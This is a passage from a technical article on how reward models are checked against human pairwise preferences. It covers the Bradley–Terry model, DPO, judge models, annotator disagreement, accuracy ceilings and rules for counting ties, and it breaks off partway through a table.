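# Checking reward models against human pairwise preferences, with ties and soft labels

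## What a reward model is and how it is compared with human choices

A reward model is a learned model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output, such as an answer, a poem or an image. The score is meant to reflect how much people would like the output. Developers use these scores in place of human judgement, either to train another model or to choose among its outputs. They usually check a reward model by taking pairs of outputs that people have already compared and counting how often the model gives the preferred output the higher score.

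In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. A program can compute the reward in chess, but nobody can write down a formula for a good poem, though most people can tell a better one from a worse one. People could supply every reward by hand, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and video games, fitted a scorer to the answers, and used it to supply the rewards instead. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They asked for comparisons rather than marks out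 of ten because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the answers were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

### One comparison, from prompt to score

In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Poem A rhymes in neat couplets, while Poem B is looser and mentions the goldfish's three-second memory. Reward models exist for cases like this, where neither response is correct or incorrect.

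An annotator (a person who judges outputs for a dataset) reads the prompt and both poems and states a preference. The form may offer more than two answers. One common scale has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Developers usually then keep only which output was preferred, not how strongly. The resulting training pair consists of the prompt *x*, the chosen output *y*⁺ and the rejected output *y*⁻. Some teams have annotators rank several outputs at once, which produces many pairs. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI presented its InstructGPT models, annotators ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Labels collected in any of these formats are judgements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the wider field, warns against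 treating them like the answers in a mathematics dataset, since two reasonable annotators may disagree.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which turns the model's last internal state into a single number instead of assigning probabilities to the next word. The model processes the prompt with poem A and returns a score, then separately does the same for poem B. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B.

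### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a comparison, the developers need a rule that connects two scores to one human choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and got its name from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It says that the probability of preferring A to B is

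$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta r}} = \sigma(\Delta r),$$

where *r* is the score, Δr = r(x,A) − r(x,B) is the reward gap, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win. For the goldfish poems the gap is 1.0, and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is 0.73. The model gives poem A a 73% chance of being the annotator's choice.

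Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big).$$

The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose poem A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chose B. The size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Choices that the model already predicts with confidence therefore barely change the gap.

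Both formulas depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both poems' scores gives 12.0 and 11.0, but the gap is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore can't be used to judge a poem without another score for the same prompt to compare it with. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the InstructGPT team shifted all scores so that example answers written by its annotators averaged zero. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 2.0, however, raises the probability to 0.88, because the probability depends on the size of the gap.

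*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Every output has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score with some personal bias and picks the output that then looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two outputs follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the Bradley–Terry probability is the share of annotators who would choose A, which here is about 73 in 100. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the same reasoning gives a slightly different curve, the Thurstone model.

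These assumptions can fail. Fang and colleagues point to preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, which no list of scores can reproduce. Sun and colleagues stress a practical difficulty, which is how few comparisons each output gets. In public chatbot rankings, which use the same formula, 130 models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each output appears in one comparison, and the reward model must then score outputs that nobody has compared. Nobody has asked 100 people about the goldfish, so if the model gives 0.73, that figure comes from resemblances between this pair and thousands of others.

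### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, partly because the reward model is only accurate for outputs of roughly the kind it was trained on. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

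where KL measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each output and multiplies it by e^{r/β}, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. It follows that the odds of writing poem A over poem B grow by a factor of e^{Δr/β}. With β at 0.5 and a gap of 1.0 that is about 7. With β at 0.1 it is about 22,000. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt again changes nothing, because the rescaling removes it, but the width of the gap matters a great deal.

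Rafailov and colleagues then run the solution backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, a policy also determines a reward. To find it, divide the probability that the policy gives an output by the probability that the starting model gave it, take the logarithm, multiply by β, and add a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels in the gap, which for the two poems comes to

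$$\Delta r = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)} \right).$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. The goldfish pair would again enter as a chosen and a rejected output, and training would make poem A more probable relative to poem B than it was under the starting model.

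Best-of-N selection samples N outputs from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and gives the user the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so any transformation that preserves the order would select the same output, as Sun and colleagues note. Rejection sampling starts the same way, often with 10 to 30 outputs per prompt, and then trains the policy further on the selected outputs.

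The rule that constants do not matter fails for a variant of rejection sampling that keeps the highest-scoring outputs across all prompts. In Lambert's example of this variant, with five prompts and four outputs each, none of the fifth prompt's outputs are among the five kept. Adding 0.5 to every score for that prompt would put at least three of its outputs among the five, though it would leave every comparison between outputs for the same prompt unchanged. Picking the best output within each prompt avoids this problem.

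### Judge models

So far this section has covered scalar reward models, which learn from comparisons to score an output with a single number. The alternative is a judge model, which is a general language model, or a vision-language model for images and video. Developers prompt it with instructions on what to look for in an output, and it returns a verdict. It needs no comparison data of its own.

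Some judge models compare two answers directly. A widely used prompt, which Lambert reprints, shows both answers and asks for A, B or C, with C meaning a tie. These judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *Open Rubric System* (2026) runs each pair twice with the order swapped. Other judge models score one answer at a time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) has the judge give each of four answers a whole number from 1 to 10. In some conditions, the paper repeats the call several times and averages the scores. The answer with the strictly highest mean wins.

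A scalar reward model returns a number with many decimal places, so it almost never gives two different outputs exactly the same score, whereas a judge choosing from ten whole numbers often does. The judge also assigns a probability to every possible score, and averaging the scores weighted by those probabilities gives a finer-grained figure, the expected score. Unlike the scalar model's scale, the judge's has no built-in link to human choices. Unless someone has fitted the judge to human comparisons, there is no reason to read the 1.0 gap between scores of 8 and 7 as a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scored output.

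### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy asks less of the scores than the Bradley–Terry model does. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models, count a win when the chosen output scores higher than the rejected one, and report the percentage of wins:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } r(x,y^{+}) > r(x,y^{-})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

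A model that scores at random gets 50% of pairs right. Pairwise accuracy can also be measured for a policy trained with DPO, using the reward implied by its probabilities, and for a judge model, using its scores or its verdict. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a model picks the one correct output from four, where guessing gets 25%, so its results are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

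The pairs must be held out from the reward model's training, because otherwise high accuracy could reflect memorization. Annotators can be held out too. The InstructGPT team divided its annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out annotators and 72.4% for those whose choices were used in training. The small drop is decent evidence that the models had learned something more general than the tastes of particular annotators.

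The count uses only the sign of the gap. If the annotator chose poem A, scores of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B count as a win, and so do 1.01 and 1.00, or 20 and 10. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the model's probability for the goldfish pair from 0.73 to 0.99995. Calibration, which is how well such probabilities match the frequencies with which people choose, needs a separate test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls for checking held-out accuracy, calibration and the behaviour of the system trained with the reward model.

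### Ties, hard labels and soft labels

The formula for accuracy also works only if every pair has a winner. A human tie is a pair that annotators marked as equal or could not choose between. A model tie is a pair whose responses get equal scores from the reward model, or scores closer than a chosen threshold. Evaluators have to drop tied pairs or adopt a rule for counting them. Some reward models predict ties directly.

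A hard label is a single recorded outcome, such as "A preferred", the majority winner of a vote, or one whole-number score. It doesn't record how close the decision was. With a hard label, the Bradley–Terry loss also keeps falling as the gap widens in favour of the preferred response. If the label is A, the loss on the goldfish pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3.

A soft label is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly or how often A is preferred. If seven annotators in ten choose poem A, the label is 0.7, and the loss is a weighted average of the loss for "A preferred" and the loss for "B preferred", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85, where the model's probability is 0.7, and rises if the gap widens further. Soft labels have been used since the start of the modern method. Christiano and colleagues stored each comparison as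 a pair of weights, with all the weight on one clip if the contractor chose it and half on each if the contractor called them equal. They left out pairs that contractors could not compare.

Two questions remain. The first is how a reward model's agreement with human choices is related to the results of training with it. The second is whether and when ties, vote shares and a judge's expected scores make a better training signal than a single hard label. The answers to both depend on how people make these comparisons.

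## How people compare outputs and how often they disagree

The simplest way to compare two outputs is to ask an annotator which is better, with no other answer allowed. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports this way. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. A forced choice produces a winner even when neither output is better. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset, whose chosen and rejected responses were identical.

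Other forms offer more answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and can pick either response or call a draw. BigCodeArena, a similar platform for programming tasks, has separate buttons for "Tie" and "Both Bad". On graded forms, such as the five-point scale in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people also indicate how strong their preference is.

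Some pairwise preferences are calculated from separate ratings. For HelpSteer2, a dataset of chatbot responses, annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and researchers later subtracted one score from the other. A tie in that dataset means that two responses received the same score, perhaps without any annotator considering which was better.

### What a tie can mean

An annotator might mark the two goldfish poems as equal for several reasons. The poems may be so alike that the annotator sees no difference, or they may differ a lot, with the neat rhymes of one worth about as much as the joke in the other. Both may be bad. The annotator may also be unable to decide, which is more likely with two long proofs than with two short poems.

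A single tie button records all four cases the same way, although they should be scored differently. In the first two, both outputs should get equal scores. Two bad poems should also get equal scores, but lower ones than a decent poem for the same prompt. An annotator who can't decide gives no information about the difference between the outputs, which is a reason to leave such pairs out, as Christiano and colleagues did.

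Annotators differ in how readily they call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetics, one annotator never called a tie and another did so in 25.7% of comparisons. The annotators who called more ties agreed less with the group's consensus.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena votes were more common between closely matched chatbots. Among pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decided votes between them, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for pairs in which the weaker chatbot still won at least 40% of the decided votes. Across all these pairs, the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575. This fits the natural reading of a tie as a small difference in quality, though only six of the 34 pairs in Lee's main sample were so closely matched.

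Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, sorted 106,000 individual votes by the difference between the two chatbots' ratings. Draws were about equally common whatever the difference, and only slightly rarer in the tenth of votes where it was largest. The prompt had more effect on how often people voted for a draw. In a sample of 3,000 votes, draws were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy, and 35% more likely on those it rated as fully objective. Two chatbots asked for the capital of France will probably both get it right, even if one is much better at harder questions. The team also found that rating systems predicted votes, including draws, slightly better when they didn't update the ratings after draws.

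The two results can both be true. Lee averaged over hundreds of prompts for each pair of chatbots, so most of the remaining variation comes from differences between the chatbots. In single votes, the prompt varies too. The two analyses may also have counted ties differently. Draws made up 30–40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' data, and including or excluding "both bad" votes makes a large difference. The analysis of single votes is more relevant to reward models, because they score single outputs. A tie between two answers is weak evidence that the systems behind them are equally good.

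### What a split vote can mean

If six people choose poem A and four choose poem B, some of the four may have clicked without reading, a problem that more careful annotators would fix. The request may have been ambiguous, so that some people judged the poems as children's verse and others as jokes, and a clearer prompt would fix that. Or four people in ten may dislike neat couplets and would choose B again next week, in which case no change to the annotation process would remove the split. A dataset with one vote per pair can't show that a split exists.

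Asking the same people twice helps to separate lasting differences in taste from inconsistency, because a lasting taste should produce the same answer both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the comparisons they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better", though the sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance. A participant who has an 80% chance of choosing one response each time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A good part of the disagreement between people may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency.

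In *EditScore* (2025), which presents a reward model for image editing, experts worked in pairs and discussed their judgements. This raised the rate of full agreement by 12.12% on one dimension, whether an edit was consistent with the original image. Discussion could therefore resolve some disagreements, although it can also produce agreement because one person gives way.

### The "Diverging Preferences" study

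*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on why annotators disagree. Most public datasets had contained either one vote per pair or a merged label. With help from the datasets' creators, the researchers released the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response. The researchers treated a one-point difference in score as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

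The researchers called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone had answered with a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

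| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
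| Safety | How to treat a possibly harmful request | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to decline a task as beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | An answer against a refusal | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes that some missed or thought minor | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Sensible people could choose either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, and that over 75% of cases involve things like length, complexity or how people interpret a vague prompt.

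That conclusion is plausible but probably a little too strong. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without questioning the annotators again. A careless click on a pair whose responses differ in length looks the same as a disagreement about length. The three researchers who assigned causes to a fresh sample agreed only moderately, with a kappa (a measure of agreement explained below) of just under 0.6.

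In the second half of the study, the team examined how reward models handle contested pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, once on majority labels and once on every individual vote. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it favoured, where 0.5 would mean that the two responses in each pair received equal rewards.

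| Kind of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly contested | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

The last row contains contested pairs, where each response was significantly preferred by at least one annotator. The models gave smaller gaps to agreed ties, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good. But they gave contested pairs gaps about as large as those for pairs with an agreed preference. This is unsurprising with majority labels, because a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a four-to-zero vote. Training on all votes, which is one way of training on vote shares, shrank the gaps for every kind of pair,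 but the gaps for contested pairs remained about as large as those for pairs with an agreed preference.

The size of the gap did not help identify contested pairs. For models trained on majority labels, a randomly chosen contested pair had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response as well as an average did better, reaching 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2. Their pairwise accuracy on MultiPref was about the same as that of the majority-label models (66.4% against 66.3%), so accuracy alone did not show this difference.

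A judge model behaved similarly on MultiPref, picking a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner, but in only 43% of pairs they agreed were ties. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57%) than when they agreed on one (65%). Since the reward gap determines how strongly training favours one output over another, training on such scores pushes a policy towards the majority's preference about as strongly as if everyone shared it.

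### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It depends heavily on how many answers there are and how often people use each. Cohen's kappa and its extension to several annotators, Fleiss's kappa, correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if annotators answered at random, using each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one check in *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed in 97.75% of cases, but kappa was −0.010. Nearly every item had passed, so chance alone would have produced 97.77%. The high raw figure was no evidence that the annotators could agree on which items were the exceptions.

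The same correction matters for a comparison in *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a project on reward models for generated video. Five annotators labelled a set of videos in two ways. Their raw agreement was 54.67% when they compared two videos and 77.33% when they judged one video at a time as a pass or a fail on a specific criterion. Lian and colleagues take this as a reason to collect pass/fail labels, from which they build both decided pairs and ties for training.

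The tasks differ, however, and raw agreement exaggerates the contrast. Kappa was 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for pass/fail. Putting these figures into the formula gives a chance agreement of about 30% for comparisons and 55% for pass/fail. A figure of 30% is only possible with at least four answers, so the annotators comparing videos had more ways to disagree. Whether a hand is deformed also has something closer to a correct answer than which of two videos is better, and pass/fail annotators never have to rank two videos that both pass. Pass/fail still has the higher kappa, but that doesn't make single judgements more reliable in general. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, comparisons were more consistent than ratings on a five-point scale, which some annotators used very differently from others. One annotator gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81%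 of the time.

Recent agreement figures are mostly higher where annotators choose between two texts. The experts in Lv and colleagues' study agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43, and were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for those on the arts. Annotators for *LegalRewardBench* (2026) followed written criteria, and a double-blind check of 5% of the 1,331 pairs found about 80% agreement.

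### The ceiling on accuracy

If people disagree, no reward model can match every vote. Let *p* be the share of people who would choose A among those who state a preference. A reward model scores one output higher and so always gives the same answer for a pair. Tested against the vote of a new, randomly chosen person, it is right with probability *p* if it favours A and 1 − *p* if it favours B. The best it can do is to side with the majority on every pair, so

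$$\text{ceiling} = \text{mean of } \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

If people split 90:10 on half the pairs in a test set and 60:40 on the other half, a perfect model gets 90% of the first half right and 60% of the second, for an average of 75%.

Two people agree if both choose A or both choose B, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 82% for the first half and 52% for the second, or 67% overall. A reward model with 72% accuracy would therefore agree with people more often than people agree with each other, though it would still be below the ceiling. It would not have better judgement than people, because each of the two people being compared sometimes holds the minority view, whereas a model can side with the majority every time. A person asked to guess what most people would choose could do the same.

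For any pair, the ceiling on a model's accuracy against single votes is at least as high as human agreement, and the two are equal only if everyone agrees or the vote is exactly even. Yet human agreement is often treated as the ceiling itself. Lv and colleagues call their experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for models trained on these labels. Their own system reached 65.68%, and they conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But 71.4% is the lowest value the ceiling could have, and it would apply only if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split. If every pair instead split about 83:17, two experts would still agree 71.4% of the time, but a perfect model would match about 83% of single votes.

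Their test was also easier than matching single votes, because each label was the majority vote of at least three experts. If every pair split 83:17, a perfect model would match about 92% of majority-of-three labels. The system could have been about 6 or about 26 percentage points below its ceiling, and which one can't be determined from the agreement figure.

A correctly calculated ceiling accounts for only part of a model's error. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ratings of how safe streets look. With about seven ratings per image, disagreement between raters capped the possible correlation with the average rating at an estimated 0.737. The model reached 0.262, so it could still improve substantially.

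### Majority votes and unanimous pairs

Collecting more votes raises the ceiling, and so does throwing away contested pairs. For the test set with 90:10 and 60:40 pairs, the ceilings are:

| Label used for testing | 90:10 pairs | 60:40 pairs | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 90.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Majority of three | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Majority of five | 99.1% | 68.3% | 83.7% |
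| Three votes, unanimous pairs only | 99.9% | 77.1% | 93.6% |

With enough votes per pair, the majority label would almost always match the majority of the whole population, and the ceiling would approach 100%. By Lee's formula, it takes about 2.63/(p − 0.5)² votes to have a 90% chance of detecting that a split isn't even, where p is the share of people who prefer one of the outputs. That is around 16 votes for a 90:10 split and 263 for a 60:40 split, but most preference datasets have between one and five votes per pair. Accuracy on majority labels also measures agreement with the majority rather than with individual people, so a model that gets every label right on 60:40 pairs would still disagree with four people in ten.

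Keeping only unanimous pairs raises the ceiling mostly by increasing the share of easy pairs. Three voters agree on 73% of the 90:10 pairs but only 28% of the 60:40 pairs, so the test set shrinks by half and the 90:10 pairs come to make up almost three quarters of it. In nearly a quarter of the 60:40 pairs that remain, all three voters happened to hold the minority view.

Developers often filter out pairs on which annotators disagree or have only a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on "much better" pairs because the "slightly better" judgments were too inconsistent. The remaining labels are more reliable, but accuracy on them can't be compared with accuracy on unfiltered pairs. It is also weak evidence of how a reward model handles outputs of similar quality, which a policy mostly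 produces late in training.

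## How ties are counted when accuracy is calculated

Evaluators usually drop human ties and calculate pairwise accuracy on the pairs for which people stated a preference. They still need a rule for when the model scores both responses in one of these pairs equally. Some drop these model ties too, some count them as wrong, and some give half a point for each. Another approach keeps every pair, including human ties, and grades the model on whether it correctly chooses A, B or tie.

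The first three rules give nearly the same accuracy for a scalar reward model, which rarely ties, but they can differ by tens of percentage points for a model that scores in whole numbers.

### One example under four rules

Suppose people compare 100 pairs, state a preference for 70 and call the other 30 ties. Model A never predicts ties, while Model B often does. The symbols in the table come from *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a paper on machine translation that is the source of most current practice.

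| Outcome | Symbol | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decided, and the model agrees | C | 52 | 36 |
| People decided, and the model prefers the other output | D | 18 | 9 |
| People decided, and the model ties | T_m | 0 | 25 |
| People tied, and the model picks a winner | T_h | 30 | 12 |
| People and model both tie | T_hm | 0 | 18 |

| Rule | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
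| Drop human ties and model ties | C / (C + D) | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| Drop human ties, count model ties as wrong | C / (C + D + T_m) | 74.3% | 51.4% |
| Drop human ties, give half credit for model ties | (C + ½T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | 74.3% | 69.3% |
| Score all three outcomes | (C + T_hm) / all pairs | 52.0% | 54.0% |

Model B has higher accuracy if model ties are dropped or if all three outcomes count. Model A has higher accuracy under the other two rules, by 5 points under one and 23 points under the other.

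When model ties are dropped, the models are scored on different pairs. Model B's 80% comes from 45 pairs and Model A's 74.3% from 70, and the 25 pairs that B tied are probably harder than average. If A ranked 15 of those 25 correctly, it ranked 37 of the other 45 correctly, or 82.2%, which is higher than B's 80% on the same pairs. Under this rule, a model can raise its accuracy by tying whenever the outputs are hard to separate.

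Counting model ties as wrong creates the opposite incentive. Someone could break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each of Model B's scores. About half of the 25 tied pairs would then be ranked correctly by chance, and accuracy would rise from 51.4% to about 69.3%, even though the random numbers contain no information about the outputs.

With half credit, the same trick gains nothing on average. Half credit also matches the average result when a system has to choose between two outputs with equal scores and picks at random. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, picked a winner at random for each tie from LiFT, a video reward model that scores from 1 to 3. The drawback is that half credit can't distinguish a model that ties on every decided pair from one that scores at random, since both get 50%.

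The same choice arises in training. In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) use only pairwise preferences to train a judge model that scores single responses. The judge scores the chosen and rejected responses several times each, and each score is rewarded based on how it compares with the other response's scores. One version of the reward is the logistic function of the score difference, which gives a tie half credit (0.5). Another is 1 if the chosen response scores strictly higher and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts the same as a mistake.

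### How much the rule matters in practice

Machine translation researchers have used all three rules for model ties. Since 2010, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) has tested automatic metrics against human scores. These metrics score translations much as reward models score outputs. The workshop's main statistic for single translations was Kendall's τ, which equals twice the accuracy minus one on decided pairs. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the workshop counted metric ties as wrong in 2010–2012, dropped them in 2013, gave them the equivalent of half credit in 2014–2016, and counted them as wrong again in 2017–2020.

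On the workshop's English–German data from 2022, these rules give very different rankings of the same 18 scorers. GEMBA-GPT-4, a prompted judge that ties on 69.6% of pairs, comes first if ties are dropped, tenth if they get half credit and fifteenth if they count as wrong. Metric-X, a trained scorer that ties on only 0.7% of pairs, comes third if ties are dropped and first in the other two cases.

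Both ways of inflating τ worked on real data. Under the rule that counts ties as wrong, breaking ties at random raised the τ of MaTESe, another metric that often gives tied scores, from −0.459 to about 0.15. To exploit dropped ties, Deutsch and colleagues sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bins. The variant of τ that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 leaves a sentence out of the average if all its translations get the same score. With few bins, this excluded many difficult sentences, and the correlation rose sharply.

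The same reversals appear among current video reward models. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on 8,000 pairs of videos. How the researchers made the two videos in each pair determines which is better, so the benchmark has no human ties. The paper reports each model's accuracy with the model's ties counted as wrong and with them dropped. The half-credit column adds half of each model's tie rate to its accuracy with ties counted as wrong, and is accurate to about a quarter of a point.

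| Reward model | Model ties | Ties counted as wrong | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 0% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| PickScore | 0% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 2% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 2% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| VideoScore v1 | 7% | 66.2% | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 5% | 64.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| VisionReward | 21% | 58.0% | 68.5% | 71.3% |
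| VideoScore2 | 27% | 47.9% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| LiFT | 61% | 19.5% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

VisionReward rises from seventh place to second when its ties are dropped, and to sixth when they get half credit. PickScore falls from second to fifth even though its accuracy does not change, because it hardly ever ties.

LiFT's accuracy is only 19.5% because it ties on 61% of pairs and those ties count as wrong. A model that tied equally often and guessed at random on the rest would also get about 19.5%. On the pairs it does decide, LiFT is right 50.7% of the time, so its scores are nearly uninformative here, not reversed. Similarly, VisionReward's accuracy on videos with shuffled segments is 27.7% with ties counted as wrong and 47.4% with ties dropped, which is close to chance.

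Li and colleagues count ties as wrong because a tie "gives no ordering for a difference people perceive". That is a good reason in this benchmark, where human raters agreed with the intended answer on 347 of 360 pairs. But the resulting accuracy combines two faults, failing to detect the difference and having a scale too coarse to express it. LiFT used only ten distinct scores for the benchmark's 15,047 clips, while VideoReward used about 15,000. Coarseness alone doesn't explain all of LiFT's ties. If its scores for the two videos in a pair were unrelated, 25.8% of pairs would tie, but 61.3% do, because paired videos share a prompt and most of their content. Coarseness is the easier fault to fix. Li and colleagues removed nearly all ties for prompted judges that answer with a digit by using the expected score.

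### Three-way accuracy

The rules for decided pairs all ignore human ties. In the example with 100 pairs, Model A picked a winner in all 30 human ties and Model B in only 12, but this difference affects only the last row of results. Ignoring human ties was a particular problem in the WMT data, where expert translators mark the errors in each translation and the weighted total becomes its score. Two translations without errors therefore tie. In English–German, 53% of pairs were ties, and in three quarters of those neither translation had an error.

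Deutsch and colleagues proposed to count a correctly predicted tie as a correct answer:

$$\text{three-way accuracy} = \frac{C + T_{hm}}{C + D + T_h + T_m + T_{hm}}.$$

They illustrate the difference with six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to swap the last two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which ranks the four translations that humans scored equally. The human scores are tied in six of the 15 pairs and differ in the other nine.

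| Metric's scores | Decided pairs right | Human ties right | Accuracy without human ties | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 89% | 93% |
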